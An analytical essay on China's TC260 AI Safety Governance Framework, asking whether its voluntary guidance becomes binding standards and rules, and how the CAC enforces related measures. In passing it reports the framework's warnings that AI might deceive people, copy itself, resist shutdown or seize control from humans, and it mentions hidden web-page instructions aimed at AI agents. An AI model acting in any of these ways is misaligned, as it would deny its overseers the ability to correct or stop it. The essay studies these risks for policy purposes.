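# China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the objection that it is voluntary and unenforceable

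## What the framework is and what critics say it lacks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is Chinese guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence and on what developers, service providers, users and government agencies should do about them. Its publisher, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), drafts China's national standards on cybersecurity, data and AI safety. TC260 released version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. All three versions list the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

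TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try "to seize control from humans". But none of the framework's three versions is legally binding, and critics argue that it therefore cannot restrain a company that would rather ignore it. Defenders reply that China makes its technology rules in stages, and that the framework is the first stage.

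### The committee and the regulator

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese institutions working on AI safety, places TC260 under the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body, which the State Administration for Market Regulation runs. The survey also covers the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has far more power over AI companies. The CAC started out controlling online content and is still the country's main censorship office, but over several reorganisations it has also become the leading AI regulator. It co-signed the industry ministry (MIIT)'s standards plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), under its Communist Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

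Accounts differ on which body TC260 belongs to. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the CAC. That is formally wrong but fits the practice, since the CAC guided the work on the framework and announced the new versions through its own channels.

Some of the companies that the framework addresses also helped to write it. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the release. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0, and Alibaba and Huawei appear in that version's acknowledgements. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology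 policy, describes the drafting of version 1.0 as a search for consensus on a text that industry would accept. This approach probably helps the framework's standing with companies, but it also makes the framework unlikely to include demands they would resist.

Each version has come out during China Cybersecurity Week, which Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) describes as a yearly September campaign with an opening ceremony, forums and an expo. The CAC gave no reason for the timing when it announced the second and third versions. The simplest explanation is that the week is the CAC's own event. Sheehan and Singer note that the CAC could have waited a week in 2025 and presented version 2.0 at the United Nations General Assembly. They take its choice of a domestic occasion as a sign that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies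 and developers. Geopolitechs explains the yearly schedule by arguing that the CAC was in no hurry to issue further binding rules after those on generative AI, and that annual updates through TC260 let it keep its influence in the meantime.

### The ladder from law to technical document

In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng arranged Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. The layers are as follows, with the ones relevant here filled in.

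| Instrument | Who issues it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The penalties in that law |
| State Council regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | The penalties in that regulation |
| CAC rule | The CAC, alone or with ministries | Depends on the rule; for generative AI, the CAC can keep a service off the market |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | A ban on sale or supply, civil liability, an entry in the credit record, prosecution if the breach is a crime |
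| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | Nothing by itself; civil liability if a company declares that it follows the standard and then falls short |
| Technical document | A standards committee or its secretariat | Nothing by itself |

The most important CAC rule for AI developers is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, of August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes its filing procedure, under which a provider whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a safety assessment before launch. The law firm DLA Piper, in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), took the approval duty to cover all AI systems and warned that the authorities could block unapproved systems hosted overseas.

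The NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) governs standards. Companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones (Article 2). Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard (Article 25), and the liabilities in the table come from Articles 36 and 37. Recommended standards also have some force, because Article 27 requires companies to announce which standards they follow and to ensure that their products and services meet them. Article 36 makes companies liable if they do not.

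TC260 cannot turn its own drafts into recommended or mandatory standards. Committees like it draft recommended standards, and the authorities may ask them to draft mandatory ones. But the standards administration issues recommended standards, and only the State Council, or a body acting for it, can approve mandatory ones. Article 10 also limits mandatory standards to certain purposes, including protecting life and national security. A standard against loss of control could plausibly qualify, so the obstacle, if there is one, is getting an authority above TC260 to support it.

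The CAC itself gave the framework the lowest formal status. In its announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, it described the framework as "a technical document" of the committee. According to DataGuidance's *China* overview of version 1.0, the framework is not a law, regulation or national standard. The NPC Standing Committee recognised five kinds of standard in the 2017 law (national, industry, local, community and enterprise). A committee's technical document is not one of them, so the liabilities for breaching a standard do not apply to it. In a January 2026 draft from its series of practice guides, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), TC260 wrote that such documents are meant to publicise standards and offer guidance on how to apply them.

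Even so, a document at the bottom of the hierarchy can matter a great deal if a higher-level rule depends on it. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document with safety requirements for generative AI services. It wasn't binding by itself, but the CAC already required a safety assessment for every filing, and companies needed to know what to assess. In practice, as Ng explained, the assessments largely followed TC260's document. TC260 later reworked it into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which covers 31 categories of risk. Both texts were formally voluntary, but developers who wanted to launch a chatbot in China had good reason to follow them.

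### Three claims in one objection

To call the framework voluntary and unenforceable is to make three separate claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Nobody contests that the framework lacks legal force. Zhang and colleagues call it "a non-binding guidance document", and Sheehan and Singer agree. In *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, the lawyer Liza Mark (2024) describes it without complaint as "non-binding yet helpful". The lack of legal force is an objection only if companies tend to neglect voluntary safety measures, and there is some evidence that they do. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three had done so. Foreign companies were not reliably better, since eight of the twenty signatories overall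 had failed to keep the promise. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. This evidence concerns other voluntary promises, so it applies to the framework only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

Critics say the framework is too vague for anyone to check compliance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* finds that version 1.0 lacks "concrete, specific guidance" on carrying out the recommended measures. The text supports this. For instance, TC260 wrote that explainability "should be constantly improved" but set no required level and no way to measure progress, so an inspector could not fail a company on that wording. Sheehan and Singer, who are otherwise well disposed to the framework, found version 2.0's measures on open-weight models "unsatisfying"; anyone can download, run and alter the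 trained parameters of these models. TC260 can fix vague wording in a new version or in a standard, so criticism of version 1.0 does not automatically apply to later versions.

The most serious claim is that nothing turns the warnings about loss of control into binding rules. Zhang and colleagues observe that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, while existing requirements mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. TC260 had already dropped such warnings once. In its February 2024 technical document, it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies or modifies itself, or helps with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It attached no tests to any of these risks. When it turned the document into a draft national standard that May, giving the text more authority, it removed the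 passage on long-term risks. After version 1.0 of the framework brought such risks back into a TC260 document, Ng left open whether they would reach the final standards.

Putting AI safety provisions into law does not guarantee that they impose new requirements. When China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #23*, judged that the revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers.

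None of these writers makes all three claims. Zhang and colleagues make the first and third, and want regulators to turn the missing duties into law. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the framework as voluntary and vague. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reach a similar overall verdict, that there has been little substantive action on global-scale risks, but they are judging China's AI safety association and AI safety in China more broadly. The full objection therefore combines claims from different sources, and a critic may hold one part of it without the others.

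The dispute depends on whether TC260's warnings become standards and the CAC enforces them. If both happened regularly, it would hardly matter that the framework was voluntary and loosely worded, because a planning document doesn't need to be binding or precise. If that never happens, more precise wording in the next version will not help much.

Defenders answer that the framework is useful as a basis for more detailed standards and rules, and was never meant to restrain anyone by itself. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with its own voluntary AI risk framework.

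### Four questions for each recommendation

The framework contains dozens of recommendations, and the objection that it is voluntary and unenforceable may apply to some but not others, so calling the whole framework "soft law" does not settle the matter. Each recommendation can be assessed by asking who must act, what exactly they must do, who checks, and what happens if they do not.

Under the filing procedure, providers of public generative AI services must assess their service against the listed risks and submit the result to the CAC for review. A provider that does not pass cannot lawfully launch the service. The recommendation on explainability, by contrast, addresses developers, providers and users together, and does not specify what they must do, who checks compliance or what happens if they fail to comply. A good deal of Chinese AI policy falls somewhere in between. For example, GB/T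 45654-2025 states exactly what to do but relies on the filing procedure for inspection and penalties.

Regulators could enforce a recommendation on loss of control through the existing registration process. Zhang and colleagues propose that the Cyberspace Administration of China make registration of a model depend on tests for dangerous capabilities and on a written policy committing the developer to specific safeguards once a model crosses a given threshold. Ng noted in 2024 that regulators could extend the existing self-assessments in this way if they became worried enough, for instance by adding a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Registration already has a responsible developer, a reviewer and a sanction, but it lacks a test for dangerous capabilities.

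## 2024 to mid-2025: the first version and the rules that followed

### What version 1.0 contains

TC260 published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024. The framework separates the risks inherent in AI technology from the risks in its use. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, from data and from AI systems. Risks in use are cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. These seven classes contain 26 named risks, from biased output to foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips.

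AI becoming uncontrollable is the last of the 26 risks. TC260 placed it among the ethical risks, after discrimination and upheavals in the social order such as new attitudes to employment and fertility. In a one-sentence entry, TC260 wrote that AI might copy itself, "become self-aware" and seize control, and the heading places all of this "in the future". The words "loss of control" also appear in an entry on AI in finance, energy and transport, but there they describe a system that goes wrong after improper use or an outside attack.

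A table at the end of the document matches each risk with technical countermeasures. It lists only one for the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable, which is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". This requirement depends on where people use a system, not on how capable it is. A hospital's diagnostic software would need emergency controls, but a far more capable model still in its developer's laboratory would not.

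The table is no better on cyberattacks. The measure it lists against using AI to attack others stops outsiders from tampering with the model, which protects the model but not the victims. TC260 was more specific about weapons. It told developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data, and wanted better tracing of what customers use AI systems for.

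Concordia AI reached a similar judgement that autumn in *AI Safety in China #17*. It found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in version 1.0, but said the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at those risks. It credited TC260 with encouraging explainability research, the sharing of information about safety incidents and international cooperation on standards.

Some passages outside the table address the problem more directly. TC260 asked developers for reliable "alignment algorithms", meaning methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with human values. It told users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be ready to switch back to manual methods after an accident. It also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. This proposal could have mattered most because it would tie a developer's duties to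 what its model can do, but TC260 did not specify the threshold or which body would keep the register.

Chinese specialists did not expect the framework to settle such details. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises four commentaries from a government-linked security journal. In one, researchers at the China Electronics Standardization Institute suggested that the framework would take effect largely through standards. The institute is listed first among the drafters of TC260-003, the committee's February 2024 technical document on generative AI services. That document is the best example of guidance gaining force.

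### How TC260-003 became a condition of launch

Article 17 of the CAC's Interim Measures had already made the safety assessment a legal duty, but it referred only to "relevant state provisions" for what the assessment should cover. Six months after the measures took effect, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out those details. Its main tests are numerical, and most measure how much content is free of 31 listed risks, such as subversion, discrimination and breach of copyright.

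| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

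The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover China's political system and history, among other subjects. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign the assessment report.

The assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8 of the document, and TC260's warning about long-term risks was in chapter 4. A provider could therefore submit a complete report without mentioning those risks.

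*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how the CAC enforced these requirements, based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If its generative AI product is for the public, it must then complete a much harder filing. It submits its self-assessment, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions, and gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts for testing the model. The model may have to go through several rounds of further training before the CAC is satisfied. One lawyer said a company cannot exactly fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some may be stuck repeating this process for a long time.

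Scholars disagree about what to call this. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan thought the process was closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's evidence favours Sheehan's view on public chatbots. The lawyers also said the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing. No official source explains what the testers look for, but everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected it to be mainly content.

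By August 2024 the CAC had accepted 190 models. The total reached 796 services by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The CAC may take down a service if its provider skips the filing, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

TC260-003 thus became binding in practice, but only for companies that want to launch a product. The Law Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) notes that the Interim Measures exclude AI that a developer does not offer to the public. The CAC also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan from its draft. Its main leverage is over access to the Chinese public, and a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in-house has nothing to file under these rules. That gap hardly matters for content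 control but matters a good deal for loss of control, because a model might escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has used it.

In April 2025 TC260-003 became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect that November. It adds requirements for models that run on a user's own device, but in some places it is less strict than TC260-003. The list of 31 risks, which was binding in TC260-003 to the extent that a voluntary document can be, is now in an appendix "for reference". Most of the numerical tests are in another reference appendix, although the 90% pass mark for answers remains in the main text. Under the standard, providers choose how many illegal inputs trigger action against a user, a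 threshold that TC260-003 had set at three in a row or five in a day.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) nevertheless calls the standard a de facto requirement, because providers still have to submit keyword libraries and evaluation data when they register. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

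### Four questions for the labelling rule

The labelling of AI-generated content went further, from a recommendation in version 1.0 to a CAC rule backed by a mandatory national standard. TC260 had called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels, from the creation of content to its distribution. The CAC and three other agencies issued the final rule in March 2025, and it took effect on 1 September together with the standard, GB 45438-2025. TC260 helped finalise the standard, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

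Unlike the recommendation on explainability, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) specifies who must act. It covers the companies that generate content, the platforms that spread it, app stores, and users who post it.

It requires generators to put a notice where people will see or hear it, such as on the opening screen of a video, and to record the provider's name or code and a reference number in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for that record and tell viewers whether an item is AI-generated, may be, or is suspected to be. There is one large exception: a provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, the provider's terms make the user responsible for labelling, and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months.

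Several parties check labelling. Platforms inspect files, app stores review labelling materials before listing a generative AI service, and providers must give regulators the same kind of materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment. As with TC260-003, the authorities added a new requirement to a procedure that companies already had to complete.

Article 13 contains no penalties of its own and refers regulators to existing laws and rules, which they have used. In February 2026 they announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became compulsory. The campaign also targeted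 invented incidents and impersonations of public figures, so the figures overstate how much regulators enforced labelling itself.

In April, the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The sanctions included warnings, formal inquiries, orders to correct the faults and penalties for the individuals responsible (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*). These measures are mild for a company of ByteDance's size, but nobody could have imposed even a warning for ignoring version 1.0.

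### Whether the framework caused any of this

Sheehan and Singer later cited labelling in the framework's favour, and both cases do show that TC260's technical work can gain real force within a year or two. But the dates make it hard to credit the framework. TC260-003 came out six months before version 1.0. The CAC published its draft labelling rule on 14 September 2024 (China Daily, *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content*, 2024), five days after version 1.0 appeared. The draft of the mandatory standard came out on the same day as the draft rule, according to Conventus Law. Five days is too short to write a rule and a technical standard, so the CAC and TC260 had most likely prepared them alongside the framework, and TC260 recommended something it knew was coming.

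Work on labels began even earlier. Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) describes an August 2023 draft guide in which TC260 specified that an on-screen notice should fill at least 0.3% of the screen's area or be at least 20 pixels high. The duty to label came before that guide, in the CAC's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", its term for media that AI generates or alters. The 2025 rule takes its visible labels from Article 17 of those rules and its hidden labels from Article 16. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) treats the 2025 rule and standard as carrying out existing obligations.

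In both cases, the CAC imposed a duty in general terms, and TC260 then worked out the details, first as guidance and later as a national standard. The guidance became a standard because there was already a binding rule that needed the detail. This is a narrower claim than the defenders', and it suggests that the framework's warnings about loss of control are less likely to follow the same path. The CAC's filing procedure required no test for that risk in 2024, so companies had no pressing need for guidance on it. On this evidence, a CAC rule that mentioned loss of control even vaguely would do more than a much better section on it in the framework.

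### The standards TC260 planned and the ones it finished

The draft AI safety standards system that TC260 put out for comment on 26 January 2025 is stronger evidence of the framework's influence. *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, says that the draft was meant to support the framework and that it addresses the framework's classes of inherent risk. But TC260 had begun this work, too, before the framework came out. According to another SESEC account, its secretariat reported in June 2024 that drafting was under way. The framework seems to have given the draft its categories, but TC260 was already working on it.

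The draft maps 24 current and future standards. Concordia AI found that some standards on misuse for cyberattacks were already approved and others were in development. TC260 had only announced that it intended to write standards on loss of control, alignment, AI agents, risk assessment and safety guardrails. One of these, a proposed guide to building AI safety guardrails, was to address loss of control directly, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it. A separate committee under the industry ministry published a draft plan that March, with standards on interpretability, risk classification and the safety of agents due in two to three years. Those would be industry standards, which rank below national ones.

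The standards that TC260 finished in the same period, by contrast, covered only harms from models already in use, Concordia AI found. The standards administration issued them on 25 April 2025 as China's first three national standards on generative AI security: GB/T 45654-2025, one on training data and one on data annotation, the labelling of examples from which a model learns. They did not restore the passage on deception, self-replication and weapons that TC260 had cut from the draft in 2024. Some requirements also became lighter in the final text. In the annotation standard, the required share of safety annotations fell from 30% to 3%, although TC260 added a minimum of 200 examples for each risk.

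These standards are only a partial test of the framework, because TC260 had circulated the drafts months before version 1.0 existed, and committees rarely add a new subject to a standard that is nearly finished. Standards that TC260 began after September 2024 would be a better test, but none of those on loss of control was ready by mid-2025. Still, TC260 only needed to restore a sentence it had written in February 2024, not add a new subject, and it did not do so in the more than seven months it had after version 1.0.

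## September 2025 to August 2026: the second version and the case for it

### What version 2.0 added

TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface attributes the update to AI progress "beyond expectation", especially reasoning models and small, capable models that anyone can download.

Loss of control became much more prominent. One of the governance principles is now "trusted application, preventing loss of control", as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) translates it. TC260 kept its 2024 scenario of an AI that seizes control and added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, which would leave people little time to react. A new appendix on trustworthy AI starts with human control and calls for a system ensuring that "humans retain the final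 decision-making authority".

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five resulting levels, from low to "extremely serious". The grading partly fixes a weakness of version 1.0, which tied emergency measures only to where people used a system. But two of the three factors concern use, so a powerful model that its developer runs only in-house would presumably score low on both.

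The second version gave more detailed warnings about weapons. TC260 explained that training data often contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that terrorists might get more help from a model that can look up documents while it answers. As in version 1.0, one remedy was to keep sensitive data out of training, and TC260 added missiles to the list of sensitive subjects. This remedy would do little about documents that a model looks up after training.

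Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. In it, TC260 warned that flaws in such a model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". The countermeasure, that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened", is vague and does not address criminal use.

Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures arranged by stage of an AI system's life. Version 2.0 recommends, for example, that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model and that companies check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment. The manual comparison fits measures like these better than it fits the advice on loss of control.

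### Circuit breakers and one-click control

TC260 recommended "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" to guard against loss of control. This is more concrete than the "emergency management and control measures" of version 1.0, because an engineer can build a shutdown switch. But the recommendation only partly specifies what must be done, and it leaves out who must do it, who checks and what follows from a failure.

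It describes a kind of device and when to use it, but does not define an extreme situation or specify how fast the system must stop or how often someone must test the switch. A stock exchange's circuit breaker, by comparison, halts trading when prices fall by a percentage that the exchange publishes in advance.

The recommendation also does not specify whether the developer, the company running the service or the customer must install the switch, or who may press it. The new layout probably makes this harder to work out. SESEC notes that version 1.0 had separate guidelines for each group, while version 2.0 arranges them by stage of the life cycle. Because the framework is a technical document, no inspector checks for a switch and there is no penalty for not having one.

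Open-weight models pose a further problem. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises an essay by Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. This would fill part of the gap by establishing who can order a halt and giving the order legal force. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

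### Sheehan and Singer's defence

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, made the best case for version 2.0 a month after its release. They compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also voluntary guidance that could inform later standards or regulation. But they think China is likely to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

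The roles of TC260 and the CAC make this plausible. Sheehan and Singer also cite examples of quick follow-up: the draft standards system released four months after version 1.0, the labelling standards, and TC260's call, ten days after version 2.0, for organisations to help draft a risk-grading standard. Only the last example concerns version 2.0, and work on labelling began before the framework existed.

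Sheehan and Singer's argument also depends on the framework's audience. If TC260 wrote it mainly for foreigners, it is best read as diplomacy. If TC260 wrote it for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, it is more likely to reflect what officials think and plan. The diplomatic reading has some support, since both versions came with an official English translation and TC260 wrote that it had created version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the audience is mainly domestic, because the launch took place at a domestic event and standards work followed version 1.0. A week after the launch, China presented a different initiative at the UN meetings, on spreading AI through the economy.

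That conclusion seems right, but it leaves open which of the framework's nearly thirty risks the ministries will act on. Sheehan and Singer write that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. Besides the thin measures on open-weight models, they find the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". They add that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and that its leaders currently give development more weight than risk.

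Sheehan gave a less confident account in May 2026, in the ChinaTalk conversation *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He had asked people involved in version 2.0 what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him these subjects were on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about them. This weakens the reading of the framework as a roadmap, at least for loss of control. Officials may still decide to regulate that risk, but including it in version 2.0 did not mean they had decided to.

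Chinese defenders put more weight on the change in thinking. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Hong's claim is modest and, as far as it goes, correct. Wang's commentary appeared on the website of the CAC, which had guided the document, so criticism there was unlikely. Still, the regulator's willingness to publish a discussion of humanity's long-term survival has some significance, because officials in China's system watch such signals closely.

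### Eleven months of standards and rules

Sheehan and Singer set no deadline for their prediction, so the record up to August 2026 can only test it in part.

| Measure | Does it bind AI companies? | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's emergency response guide, September 2025 | No | No |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Its AI article adds no duties for developers | No |
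| TC260's AI safety working group, March 2026 | No, it prepares standards | Frontier risks are among its chair's stated concerns |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes | Depends on how reviewers apply them |
| Rule on AI companions, in force July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | They set requirements, but with no reported penalty | Yes, in the form of "operational loss of control" |
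| Risk-grading standard | Still a drafting priority in April 2026 | Depends on the final text |
| TC260's proposed agent standards | Not yet written | Possibly in part |

The emergency response guide came out a week after version 2.0, too soon for the new version to have prompted it. The guide is the closest thing to a manual for the circuit breaker. TC260 advised AI service providers to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems and, if necessary, suspend a service. It sorted incidents into four levels of severity and included a procedure for reporting significant ones to regulators. But the guide focused on harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems. *AI Safety in China #23* found no reference to loss of control, although it suggested the procedures might later help with such risks. TC260 could easily have added a model that resists shutdown to its list of incidents.

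The revised Cybersecurity Law has much greater authority than the framework but sets out less for companies to do. Its new Article 20, in the chapter on support and promotion, commits the state to funding research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening oversight.

The grading standard is the most direct test of the prediction, because TC260 began it to carry out a new part of version 2.0. TC260 started quickly and then slowed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the classification and grading of AI applications was still among TC260's six priorities in April 2026, more than six months after the call for drafters. The standard, if finished, will most likely be a recommended one, and regulators in each sector would have to adopt its levels before a high grade had consequences for a company. The planned title refers to AI "application", which suggests that the standard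 may grade uses of AI more readily than models still in the laboratory.

TC260 did give AI safety more staff and status. In March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety, which had previously shared one with quantum computing and other new technologies. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI laboratory, and the vice-chairs come from government-linked bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The six priorities TC260 published days later don't mention loss of control, though work on agents and safety guardrails could include it. Concordia AI suggested watching for a new edition of the standards system, which TC260 had not yet updated to match version 2.0. Concordia AI has since joined the working group, so it is no longer a complete outsider.

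Two binding measures from April 2026 show that the Chinese government could still move quickly. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes both. The CAC and four other agencies issued a rule on AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. Version 2.0 had warned about emotional dependence on humanlike AI three months before the agencies published a draft of the rule and ten months before the final rule took effect. This supports Sheehan and Singer better than the labelling example does, because the framework's warning came before the draft. It is harder to tell whether the warning caused the rule, since the CAC was behind both the framework and the rule.

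The companion rule also shows that regulators may weaken a demand for human control when companies have to comply with it. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. In the final text, the agencies asked only for "necessary intervention measures" and for contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI says the agencies removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale.

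The ethics review measures, from the industry ministry and nine other institutions, could matter more for loss of control. They require universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The measures could therefore cover dangerous work inside a laboratory, which the CAC's filing procedure does not. Their effect depends heavily on the review criteria, and two government-linked institutes have only announced plans for supporting standards on risk assessment and review procedures. A company's own committee may also be lenient when reviewing the company's main product, although companies can send the review to an outside centre.

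Action on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, came closest to the framework's advice on human control. The rapid spread of one agent, OpenClaw, set off a series of official warnings in early 2026, mostly about data leaks, malicious plug-ins and hidden instructions in web pages. In May the CAC and other authorities jointly issued guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and say users should keep the final decision. Within eight months, an idea from version 2.0's appendix had appeared in a document from the regulator itself. But a requirement to "improve" sets no minimum, and the guidelines seem closer to official guidance than to a CAC rule. The phrase "operational loss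 of control" also suggests an agent that goes wrong while working, which is a narrower danger than an AI that seeks power.

TC260's own 90-page report on agents has a similar emphasis. It identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as leaks and unauthorised tool use, and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Some of its measures would limit agents' autonomy or let people intervene in their work, and these could become the first standards with substantive content on human control.

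Support also grew at levels of government above TC260. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". A mandatory standard would need the State Council's backing, and after that speech officials could hardly call the subject too speculative to regulate. By the end of August, however, none of the measures in the table required developers to have protections against a model escaping as a condition for training or releasing it.

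### What companies did without being compelled

The lack of binding rules would matter less if companies had followed the framework's advice voluntarily, but there are few signs that they did so on frontier risks. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety through an industry alliance in February 2026. However, promises made in Seoul in 2024 were not kept, which is a reason for caution about the new ones.

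The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers from A+ to F, gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F for their safety frameworks in July 2026. All three failed on risk assessment and existential safety. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, so location does not fully explain the low grades, but no Chinese company came near the grades of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

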